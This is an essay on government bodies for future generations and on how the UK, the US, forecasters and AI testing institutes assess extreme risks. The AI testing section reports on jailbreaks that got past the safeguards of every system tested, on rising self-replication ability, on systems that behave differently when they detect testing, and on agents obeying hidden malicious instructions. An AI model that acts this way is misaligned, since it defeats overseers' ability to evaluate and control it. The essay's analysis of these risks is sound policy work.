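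It is hard to find a Canadian decision that resulted from the paper. The centre's 2024 report *Disruptions on the Horizon* came closer to something a minister could use. It rated 35 possible disruptions, including homemade bioweapons and AI running out of control, by likelihood, timing and impact. But it assessed how each would affect Canada rather than which might end humanity, and the centre could have written it without the earlier paper.

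### Britain's Government Office for Science

The Government Office for Science, which supports the Chief Scientific Adviser, published the 2014 chapter on existential risk by Beckstead and Ord. It had invited outside experts to contribute without pay and stated that their views were not the policy of any government.

The chapter argues well for watching AI, despite weak evidence. A 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers got 29 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would match people in most professions by 2050, and an 8% chance that the consequences would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Beckstead and Ord warned against taking these figures at face value, because most of the researchers hadn't replied and people who build AI aren't experts in forecasting its effects on society. They still thought AI worth including in the government's horizon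 scanning, since this would cost very little and the AI researchers who dismissed the danger in 2009 had given no reasons.

An accompanying case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge considered geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. If people later stopped suddenly, temperatures might rise quickly, so a decision to start could be difficult to reverse. A single country, or even one rich person, could in principle make that decision for everyone.

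Nobody in government had to reply to the chapter. In 2023, before the AI Safety Summit, the Government Office for Science published its own report on future risks from advanced AI. The office described five scenarios for 2030 and said there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. Outsiders had made the same point in the 2014 chapter, which carried a disclaimer, but now civil servants were making it in the office's name. The release of ChatGPT and the approaching summit explain this change better than the chapter does.

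The office has had more influence on familiar dangers. Its 2004 study of flooding projected that annual damage could rise about twentyfold by the 2080s in the worst scenario, and ministers used it to support higher spending on flood defences. One ministry was responsible for floods, already had a budget for them and knew what to buy, whereas in 2014 no ministry was in that position for a superintelligence or a designed pathogen.

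### New Zealand's legal duty

Under a 2020 New Zealand law, the chief executive of every government department had to publish a "long-term insights briefing" at least once every three years. Chief executives wrote these independently of their ministers and consulted the public twice, first on the subject and then on a draft. They could describe the strengths and weaknesses of different policies but not say which they preferred. Ministers then had to present the briefings to parliament, where committees could ask difficult questions about them, as RNZ's *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025) explains.

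In 2025 the government proposed to replace all 34 briefings with one from the prime minister's department. The reasons given in the Governance and Administration Committee's *Public Service Amendment Bill* (2025) were that some briefings had overlapped or been of limited value, and that an official review had found that consulting twice added time and cost. The committee's majority supported the change and also removed the first round of consultation.

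Of the 94 submissions to the committee, 68 opposed the bill and five supported it, though many of the objections concerned other parts of it, such as the removal of rules on diversity. The clerk of parliament, David Wilson, objected that nearly every committee had received a briefing on its own subject and most would now get none. He suggested that departments keep writing briefings while the prime minister's department coordinated them. The opposition Labour Party doubted that departments would write any voluntarily.

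Parliament passed the bill on 27 May 2026, according to the Public Service Commission (2026). New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) requires one briefing in every three-year period from 1 June 2026, so the first is due by the end of May 2029. Officials must still write it independently of ministers and consult the public on the draft. The prime minister's department must issue guidance to other departments on long-term thinking.

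A single briefing could in theory suit extreme risks better, because such risks cut across departments. But in August 2025 the department that will write it published a draft briefing on hazards, jointly with the environment ministry, that covered earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms. In *New government document on hazards*, Wilson, Kerr and Boyd welcomed the draft's call to act before disasters but complained that it neglected catastrophes that could overwhelm the whole country, including ones caused by AI. Boyd and Wilson criticised the draft on similar grounds in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*.

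When there were 34 briefings, another department could have filled the gap, but now no other department has to. Boyd has since renewed the call for a parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk, according to Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*.

### Sweden's minister for the future

In October 2014 Sweden's new prime minister, Stefan Löfven, gave the economist Kristina Persson responsibility for strategic development, and the press called her the minister for the future. She set up groups of ministers and outside experts on the future of work, the green transition and global cooperation. She had no ministry and couldn't make other ministers change their plans, so she had to rely on persuasion and Löfven's support.

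Löfven dropped Persson in a reshuffle in May 2016 and didn't appoint a successor. The post ended while his party was still in power. It had depended on Löfven's interest in it, and no law required the work to continue after she left, as one does for New Zealand's briefings.

### Israel's commissioner

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, who had a small staff and worked inside the Knesset. He could comment on bills in a dozen fields, including the environment, health, education, science and the economy. His remit excluded defence and foreign affairs, and therefore nuclear weapons.

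Shoham could demand information from public bodies, and committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion on a bill. Governments often need to pass laws, above all the budget, by a deadline, so an official who asks for more time can threaten the whole bill. Shoham and his colleague Nira Lamay later explained that the right to ask for time gave the commission a good deal of bargaining power, though the law did not mention a veto.

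Published accounts describe these powers in much more detail than their results. Shoham advised committees on subjects such as pollution and schools, but ministries and campaigners often asked for the same changes, and it is hard to name a law that would clearly have been different without him. If his influence came mostly from quiet negotiation before a vote, there would be little record of it.

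When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't replace him, and in 2010 it repealed the law. A 2013 comparative review by the Knesset's research centre gave two reasons: the commission cost money, and members felt that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. The second reason makes Israel the best evidence that strong powers are dangerous to the body that holds them, because Shoham could delay the bills of the same members who decided whether to keep his office.

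### Hungary's green ombudsman

In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. He was one of four ombudsmen, officials who investigated complaints against public authorities and reported to parliament. He had about 35 staff and could investigate environmental complaints, comment on bills, call on people to stop activities that damaged nature, ask authorities to suspend permits and take part in court cases.

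Fülöp's best-known case was a plan to build a straw-burning power station at Szerencs, in the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. He investigated after residents and winemakers objected, and he challenged the permits. The plant was never built. Winemakers were also fighting it in court, so the outcome can't be credited to him alone, but his official investigation gave their case a standing that a local campaign would have struggled to get.

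Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012. It replaced the separate ombudsmen with a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who has one deputy for future generations and another for minorities. The deputy for future generations has fewer staff than the former ombudsman had and usually has to act through the commissioner.

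The government was weakening independent checks of all kinds, and it would probably have merged Fülöp's office even if he had only published reports. The minorities ombudsman also lost a separate office in the same reform, without having had Fülöp's powers over polluters. Writers often present the merger as punishment for a commissioner who was too strong, which may be part of the reason.

The weaker office has also had some effect. In 2018 parliament passed a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The president sent it to the Constitutional Court, the deputy submitted an opinion on the danger to groundwater, and the court struck the provision down. The power to refer the bill was the president's, but he and the judges could draw on expert work that it was the deputy's job to produce.

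### Wales

The main duty in the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 falls on about 50 public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards. They must set long-term goals, take all reasonable steps to meet them, and try to meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. The first Future Generations Commissioner, Sophie Howe, started work in 2016. Derek Walker took over in 2023 for a seven-year term, and the Welsh government gives the office roughly £1.6 million a year.

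The commissioner can't block public bodies' decisions. The commissioner's strongest power is to review how a public body makes decisions and publish recommendations. The body must follow them unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to reach the same goal, and it must publish its response. Howe used this power to examine how public bodies buy goods and services, and later how the Welsh government worked.

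Supporters' favourite example is the £1.4 billion relief road that the Welsh government had planned for the M4 around Newport. Howe argued against it at the public inquiry, but the inspector recommended building it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road because of its cost and its effect on the environment. He said that the cost alone would have been enough reason to cancel it, so the commissioner may not have changed the outcome, although she had helped to make the environmental objection respectable inside government.

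The Act's duties are hard to enforce in court. In 2019 parents in the Afan valley tried to use the Act to save a secondary school, and a judge refused to let the challenge go ahead because she thought the wording was too general and aspirational for a court to enforce in that way. This disappoints campaigners, but it may help explain why the Welsh office has outlasted the other two, since no council has lost a major project in court because of the commissioner.

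The Welsh law also inspired the 2020 British bill on long-term effects, which Lord Bird introduced in the House of Lords but which never passed. Cargill and John report that a cross-party group of MPs and peers helped create the bill and pushed the Lords to set up its committee on extreme risks. They say the group did this with only one full-time employee working for a year.

Howe and Walker have worked mostly on climate change, nature, health and poverty. The UK government makes many of the decisions that matter most for existential risk, including those on defence and most regulation of technology.

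### The United Nations and the European Union

World leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Pact opens with a warning about growing catastrophic and existential risks. In the declaration, which isn't legally binding, governments promise to consider future generations in their decisions, make more use of foresight, and meet again in 2028 to review progress.

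In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a special envoy for future generations. The declaration refers to that plan but sets no deadline or budget for the post, and no envoy seems to have started work. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so the decision will probably pass to his successor while the UN is cutting staff.

The European Union has gone a little further. Since December 2024, Glenn Micallef of Malta has been the European Commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport. A European commissioner is closer to a minister than to an ombudsman like Fülöp. In autumn 2025, a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens discussed what fairness between generations should mean. The European Commission planned a strategy on the subject for early 2026. Such a strategy can shape later proposals but gives nobody the right to delay a law. Intergenerational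 fairness also tends to mean disputes over pensions, housing and debt between people who are already alive.

### The bodies compared

The table includes Finland's future committee and the American technology office, which worked for parliaments.

| Body | Years active | Location | Powers | Main publications | Work on existential risk | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993– | Parliament | Advice, with government reports on its resolutions | Replies to the government's reports on the future | Very little | Active |
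| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1974–1995 | Congress | Advice on request | About 750 reports and papers | Studied nuclear war and anthrax attacks | Congress stopped its funding |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Prime Minister's Office | None in law, but linked to planning and budgets | National scenarios | Very little | Active |
| Policy Horizons Canada | 1996– (at first under another name) | Federal government | Advice | Foresight papers | 2023 paper | Active |
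| UK foresight programme | 1994– | Government Office for Science | Advice | Foresight studies | 2014 chapter, 2023 AI report | Active |
| New Zealand's briefings | 2020– | Every department, then only the prime minister's | Legal duty to publish | The briefings | 2025 hazards draft left out global catastrophes | Cut from 34 to one in 2026 |
| Sweden's minister for the future | 2014–2016 | Cabinet | Persuasion | Reports from working groups | None known | Post dropped |
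| Israel's commissioner | 2001–2006 | Parliament | Could demand information and time to comment on bills | Opinions on bills | None known | Not replaced, law repealed |
| Hungary's commissioner | 2008–2011 | Parliament | Could investigate, challenge permits and go to court | Case opinions, annual reports | None known | Became a deputy with less power |
| Wales's commissioner | 2016– | Independent office | Can review public bodies, which must reply | Report every five years | Very little | Active |
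| UN declaration | 2024– | United Nations | None | The declaration | The Pact it belongs to mentions existential risks | Review due in 2028 |
| EU commissioner | 2024– | European Commission | Proposes policy | Strategy planned for 2026 | None known | In office |

### Strong powers and abolition

Both of the bodies with strong powers, in Israel and Hungary, lost them within about five years, but two cases are too few to show that strong powers make a body more likely to be abolished or cut back. Of the ten national bodies in the table, five were abolished or cut back, and three of those five (the American office, the Swedish minister and the New Zealand briefings) had no power over anyone's decisions. If strength made no difference, two bodies picked at random from the ten would both be among those five about 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). This calculation doesn't consider why the Israeli and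 Hungarian bodies lost their powers.

The causes differ too. Israel fits the claim well because members of the Knesset complained about interference, but Hungary fits less well because other ombudsmen lost their offices in the same reform. New Zealand is a counterexample, since its parliamentary commissioner for the environment has used its powers to investigate public authorities and demand information from them since the 1980s.

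The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that the power most likely to get an office abolished is the power to delay the work of the people who can abolish it. Shoham could delay legislators' own bills, while the New Zealand commissioner mostly embarrasses ministers and officials, which members of parliament may even welcome. For a body on extreme risks, this favours a right to investigate and receive a reply over a power to delay.

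Whether the governing party created a body probably matters as much as the body's powers. In the United States, New Zealand and Hungary, the party that made the cuts had not created the body. Singapore's centre has never worked under a different party, because the same one has governed the country since 1959. Wales has little experience of such a change either, since Labour led every government there during the office's first ten years.

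### Weak powers and irrelevance

The Canadian paper and the 2014 British chapter support the claim that a body without powers won't matter. Both were sensible, but nobody was required to respond to them, and neither led to a visible decision. The same may happen with the UN declaration.

Singapore is the clearest exception. Its centre has no legal powers, but it works for the prime minister, senior officials from every ministry attend its meetings, and its scenarios feed into the ministries' budgets. If its account is accurate, two ministries reconsidered their plans because of notes written by a team of nine. The Hungarian deputy and the Welsh commissioner were also heard in cases where a court or a minister had to make a decision anyway.

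Each of these cases involved a decision that had to be made by a certain time. The Constitutional Court had to rule on the wells, and Drakeford had to accept or reject a motorway. Existential risks seldom present ministers with such a choice, so a weak body that studies them is more likely to be ignored than a weak body that studies roads. Someone would need to create regular occasions for the government to consider its work, for example through a yearly debate in parliament or a requirement that the finance ministry reply before each budget.

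Both claims also rest on a small and unrepresentative sample. Articles about institutions for future generations nearly always discuss Israel, Hungary and Wales, partly because earlier articles did. Malta created a guardian of future generations by law in 2012, but hardly anyone writes about it. Writers are also more likely to cover a powerful commissioner who loses a fight with parliament than the closure of an advisory unit, which usually happens when its last few employees move to other jobs. The published record therefore probably misses many weak bodies that closed, and makes strong powers look more dangerous to an institution's survival than they are.

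## How official bodies assess extreme risks

The UK government publishes more about possible disasters than most governments do. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 95 risks and scenarios, from heavy snow to an attack on a NATO ally, but not human extinction.

### How Britain makes its register

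The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) sets out the method, which has six main steps:

1. A department or agency takes charge of each risk.
2. It writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version that is still plausible after it has ruled out highly unlikely ones. For a pandemic, the scenario is an unknown germ that makes up to half the population ill.
3. It estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks, because threats from people change faster. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intentions, their ability and the weakness of their targets.
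4. It scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials then combine these into one impact score.
5. Experts from universities, industry, charities and government challenge the scores, and officials rate their confidence in them.
6. Officials plot each risk on a grid with five columns for likelihood and five rows for impact.

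| Score | Likelihood over the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses the same likelihood bands. The figures for deaths and costs come from the 2025 edition. They have probably not changed, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also gives 200 deaths as the limit of "moderate" in the 2026 edition.

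A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The 2026 edition gives a failure of the water supply the same scores, after officials found that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought. They group some secret risks and plot each group at its average position, so a reader can't tell how bad the worst risk in the group is.

The method suits emergency planning. Officials want a representative set of disasters rather than a complete list, so that they can prepare for the consequences many disasters share.

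### Why AI isn't on the grid

The UK government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuous problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. Officials assess them separately because they think a single probability and impact score works badly for a problem with no clear beginning.

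In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to including them in his written answer, but he said the technology department kept its own register of AI risks, which did include them.

Calling AI a chronic risk makes more sense for its effects on jobs or public trust than for an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone release a virus, since either could become an emergency within days. The government has partly dealt with this by making departments show how chronic risks could worsen sudden ones. The 2026 guide notes, for example, that AI makes cyberattacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. But this only works for disasters already in the register, and the public grid does not include a sudden danger that comes from AI itself.

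### An extinction risk on the grid

Suppose, as an invented example, that humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct in the next 50 years, and that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving all 50 years is 0.99, so the chance of surviving any five of them is 0.99^(5/50), or about 0.999. That leaves a 0.1% chance of extinction in five years. Britain has roughly 68 million people, so the expected number of British deaths is 68 million × 0.001, or about 68,000.

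Compare this with a hazard that has a 25% chance of killing 1,000 people in the same five years. The expected number of deaths is 250. If we score both on deaths alone, and add the pandemic for comparison, the top of the grid looks like this:

| Impact | Below 0.2% | 0.2–1% | 1–5% | 5–25% | Above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Catastrophic | Extinction | | | Pandemic | |
| 4 Significant | | | | Hazard that kills 1,000 | |

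Extinction is one row higher than the smaller hazard but three columns to the left. Many risk managers multiply the row and column scores to rank risks, although the government doesn't tell readers to do this. Multiplying gives 5 for extinction and 16 for the smaller hazard, even though extinction has about 270 times as many expected deaths.

The top band for deaths has no upper limit. An accident that kills 1,001 people therefore scores 5, the same as Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and the same as the death of all 68 million people in the country. The upper limit of each lower band is five times that of the one before. If the bands continued like that, 68 million deaths would score 11.

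The lowest likelihood band has the same problem, because chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion both score 1.

### When the probability is a guess

Ranking risks by expected deaths works for floods, which happen often enough for officials to estimate their frequency. It is unreliable for extinction, because the figure of 68,000 expected deaths comes from multiplying a known population by a guessed probability.

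In the example, extinction has more expected deaths than the smaller hazard if its probability over 50 years is above about 1 in 27,000. Nobody can tell whether the probability of a new danger is 1 in 2,700 or 1 in 270,000. The ranking would therefore depend on whose guess the officials used, and anyone who wanted money to work on a risk they cared about could argue for a slightly higher probability.

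A single figure can also hide disagreement. If half the experts are convinced the risk is 2% and the other half are convinced it is zero, the average is 1%, which none of them believes. The government would learn more by finding out why they disagree than by recording the average.

The assumption of a constant rate may also be wrong. If the whole 1% comes from a technology that nobody will be able to build for another ten years, the chance of extinction in the next five is zero. Officials who look only five years ahead would have no risk to plot until five of the ten years available for preparation had passed.

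Expected deaths also don't show how far a government could reduce a risk, which is often harder to guess than the risk itself.

I would keep the grid for ordinary emergencies and list separately anything that could kill more than a million people in Britain. Ministers would then at least see that one of the risks in the top row differs from the others. Each entry in the separate list would give a range of probabilities, name who supplied them and say what evidence would change them.

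### What national assessments leave out

Boyd and Wilson, who proposed the parliamentary commissioner for New Zealand, studied national risk assessments in *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023). They found that governments leave out almost all of the largest risks and seldom justify the assumptions behind their rankings.

They used a sample set of risks to show how much those assumptions matter. The ranking can change with the period officials consider, the rate at which they discount later harm, the scenario they choose for each risk, and the rule they use to compare risks. Even under deliberately cautious assumptions, counting only harm to people already alive and discounting it heavily, global catastrophes looked far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest.

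This result still depends on rough probabilities, as Boyd and Wilson recognise. They propose consulting the public and a wide range of experts about the assumptions before ranking any risks.

The British method helps explain the omissions. It begins with departments, which tend to miss dangers that none of them is responsible for. Officials also discard highly unlikely versions of each disaster before scoring it, and human extinction is nearly always one of those versions. Finally, the scores mainly count harm inside Britain. The 2025 register includes a "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries but rates its impact 4, one step below a failure of the national electricity grid. Yet even a nuclear war fought entirely abroad could cause a nuclear winter in Britain, which would surely do more harm than a grid failure.

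### The American assessment

In December 2022 the US Congress ordered a broader assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act, now in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's definition, because under the act a permanent collapse of civilisation that left survivors would count only as a global catastrophe.

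The Act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to report within a year and then every ten years. The reports had to include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, separate estimates for the most worrying threats where feasible, a comprehensive list of threats including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of how the risk would change within a decade.

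The department commissioned the work from RAND, a research organisation that runs a centre for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) was the result, published in October 2024, about ten months after Congress's deadline. It covers six dangers. For each, the researchers described how it could develop, its possible consequences, the quality of the evidence, and what people could do to prevent it or recover from it.

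The American assessment covers four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, such as people's health or control over their surroundings. Its lowest band for deaths is "millions or fewer", so nearly everything Britain's register calls catastrophic falls in that band.

| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
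|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Seems to be rising, but nobody can say by how much |
| Asteroids and comets | A 3-kilometre object hits about every 10 million years | Good: traces of past impacts, and telescopes | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
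| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near future, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered germs | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, weak on when, where and how they would affect the world | Steady or falling |

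The figures for natural hazards are the most useful. An eruption every 15,000 years means about a 0.2% chance in the next 30 years, and an impact every 10 million years means about a 3 in a million chance over the same period. The researchers mostly couldn't offer a meaningful number for the dangers people create. A minister who reads an estimate ranging from "negligible" to "greater than 80%" learns only that experts disagree.

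Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, and their key findings don't include an estimate of total risk over the next 30 years, although Congress had asked for one. A total would have required a probability for AI, and any number they picked would probably have drawn more attention than the rest of the report. But the law asked for expert estimates, and they could have reported a range of these without endorsing any. They also covered six dangers rather than compiling a comprehensive list.

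They have high confidence that humans would recover from an event smaller than a catastrophe, medium confidence in what they know about recovery from a catastrophe, and low confidence in existing knowledge of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction.

They recommend developing plans when there is enough evidence to support an assessment. On its own, this would postpone planning for AI and engineered germs, where the evidence is weakest. They also recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that research can't remove, which is better advice for those two risks. Their suggestions for AI include having humans oversee high-risk decisions, keeping the ability to withdraw a system that does harm, and pausing development until safety rules are in place.

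The Act also required the department to add a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe to its emergency plans. In writing it, the department must assume that power, water and communications have failed, that state governments can barely function and that the armed forces are too busy to help. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its completion, and Congress must receive a report on the exercise a year after that. But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the strategy itself, so the other two deadlines don't begin until the department finishes it. Public evidence that it has done so is hard to find.

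An earlier version of the U.S. bill would have required the president to set up a committee of federal agencies on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. The final Act omits the committee and gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments. The next report isn't due until December 2033. Ten years is a reasonable interval for asteroids, but a 2024 forecast about AI was already out of date by 2026.

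### Asking forecasters and experts

When there is no record of past events, a government can use expert elicitation, which means asking many people for probabilities and studying where they differ. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the largest such exercise on human extinction.

The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and 89 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments on world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and later in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments and for accuracy on questions they could check within a few years. Forecasts about extinction by 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for those questions the organisers rewarded people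 who correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported these median estimates for the period to 2100 in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023):

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
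|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Engineered germs | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' estimates were closest on nuclear catastrophe, which people have studied for decades, and furthest apart on extinction from engineered germs, where they differed by a factor of 100. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap on extinction.

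At a constant rate, the superforecasters' 1% by 2100 is about 0.06% over five years, and the experts' 6% is about 0.4%. These would be in neighbouring columns on the British grid, but the first implies about 44,000 expected British deaths and the second about 270,000.

Both groups may have been biased. People who think extinction is unlikely seldom make a career of studying it, so the experts may have started out more worried than other people with the same knowledge. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions about elections and wars in the next year or two, where predicting little change is usually right. That habit may make their forecasts about a new technology less accurate.

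By 2025 the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts, and both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The median expert had predicted that an AI system would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in 2030. The median superforecaster had predicted 2035. An AI system reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to the actual outcomes, and experts about 25%.

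The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across all the questions the institute could check, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had expected some climate technologies to improve faster than they did. People who forecast well in the short term were no more or less worried about extinction than those who forecast badly, so the results don't show which group to believe about 2100. They do mean that any 2022 estimate of AI risk that relied on slow progress needs revising. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, although a system's ability to win mathematics prizes doesn't mean it will kill people.

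To find out what the disagreement was about, the institute ran a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on the question. By the end, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The groups mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030 but differed over the longer term, especially over how quickly powerful AI would arrive and how well people would respond to it. Governments therefore can't expect the next few years to settle these longer-term disagreements.

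### Testing AI systems

AI is unusual among extreme risks because officials can examine the systems that could cause a disaster before one happens. They can test whether a system is able to do things that a catastrophe would require, though they can't measure the probability of extinction.

Britain founded the first government institute for assessing extreme risks from AI in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said its purpose was to deepen understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI. Its staff ask an AI system questions that a weapons-maker would need answered and compare its replies with those of human specialists. They also give the system a computer and a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and write prompts meant to get past its safeguards.

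The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarised two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In simplified tests of the skills a system would need to copy itself onto other computers, the success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute's experts got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but for one kind of biological misuse this took ten minutes with one system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Unlike a register, such tests can show which defences are improving and by how much.

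Tests have limits too. A system that fails a test may succeed for someone with a better prompt, and some systems now behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation. Finally, a system that can copy itself in a simplified setting is far from one that could escape and disempower humanity, and testers can examine only some of the steps in between.

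The institute can't test a system before release if the company refuses, as Anthropic reportedly did in 2026. It also belongs to a government department that promotes the AI industry, but it can warn ministers directly, as it did in November.

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and it worked with the British institute to test two models before their release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks, voluntary standards and foreign AI. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American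 models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

The centre could test DeepSeek's models without permission because the company had released them for anyone to download, but it needs American companies' consent to test theirs. It also belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business, so a comparison that favours American models over a Chinese rival's deserves independent checking.

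### International assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the 2023 summit in Britain, and its chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts review published research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce them, but they don't recommend policies. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026), the second edition found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and more than 30 countries supported it. *Time* reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second.

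The 2026 edition says that current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require but are improving in relevant ways. It says experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and it doesn't give a probability. It also reports that systems have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable. Because the report relies on published research, it would miss an alarming discovery that a company kept secret.

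The United Nations created a second reviewing body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, and no more than two can come from the same country or employer. The panel must produce a report every year for a UN meeting on AI governance. The first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can't cover military uses, including AI in nuclear command, which is one of the clearer ways AI could contribute to a global catastrophe.

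| Body | Mandate | Access to models | What it publishes | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced AI, research its risks, advise ministers | Before release, if the company agrees | Selected results, research and testing software | Part of a government department |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary standards, national security tests, assessments of foreign AI | By agreement, or by downloading open models | Guidance and some evaluations | Part of the Commerce Department |
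| International AI Safety Report | Review the science without recommending policy | None of its own | One main report a year, with shorter updates | Experts control the text, but the British institute provides its staff |
| UN scientific panel | Review the science of non-military AI | None of its own | A report every year | Members serve as individuals, and the General Assembly appoints them |

The two bodies that can test unreleased models answer to governments with an interest in the industry, while the two more independent bodies rely on what others publish. The international reviewers would be far more useful if governments gave them confidential test results and the right to report their general conclusions.

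The UN has also tried to compare AI with other dangers. For its first *Global Risk Report*, published in 2025, it surveyed more than 1,100 people in governments, companies, universities and charities in 136 countries. They rated 28 risks by likelihood and severity, and said how well prepared international institutions were for each. The answers are a good guide to what worried these people and where they thought institutions were unprepared. They are less useful for judging unfamiliar dangers such as engineered germs, because people who have never thought about a danger have to guess, and combining many such guesses doesn't make them reliable.
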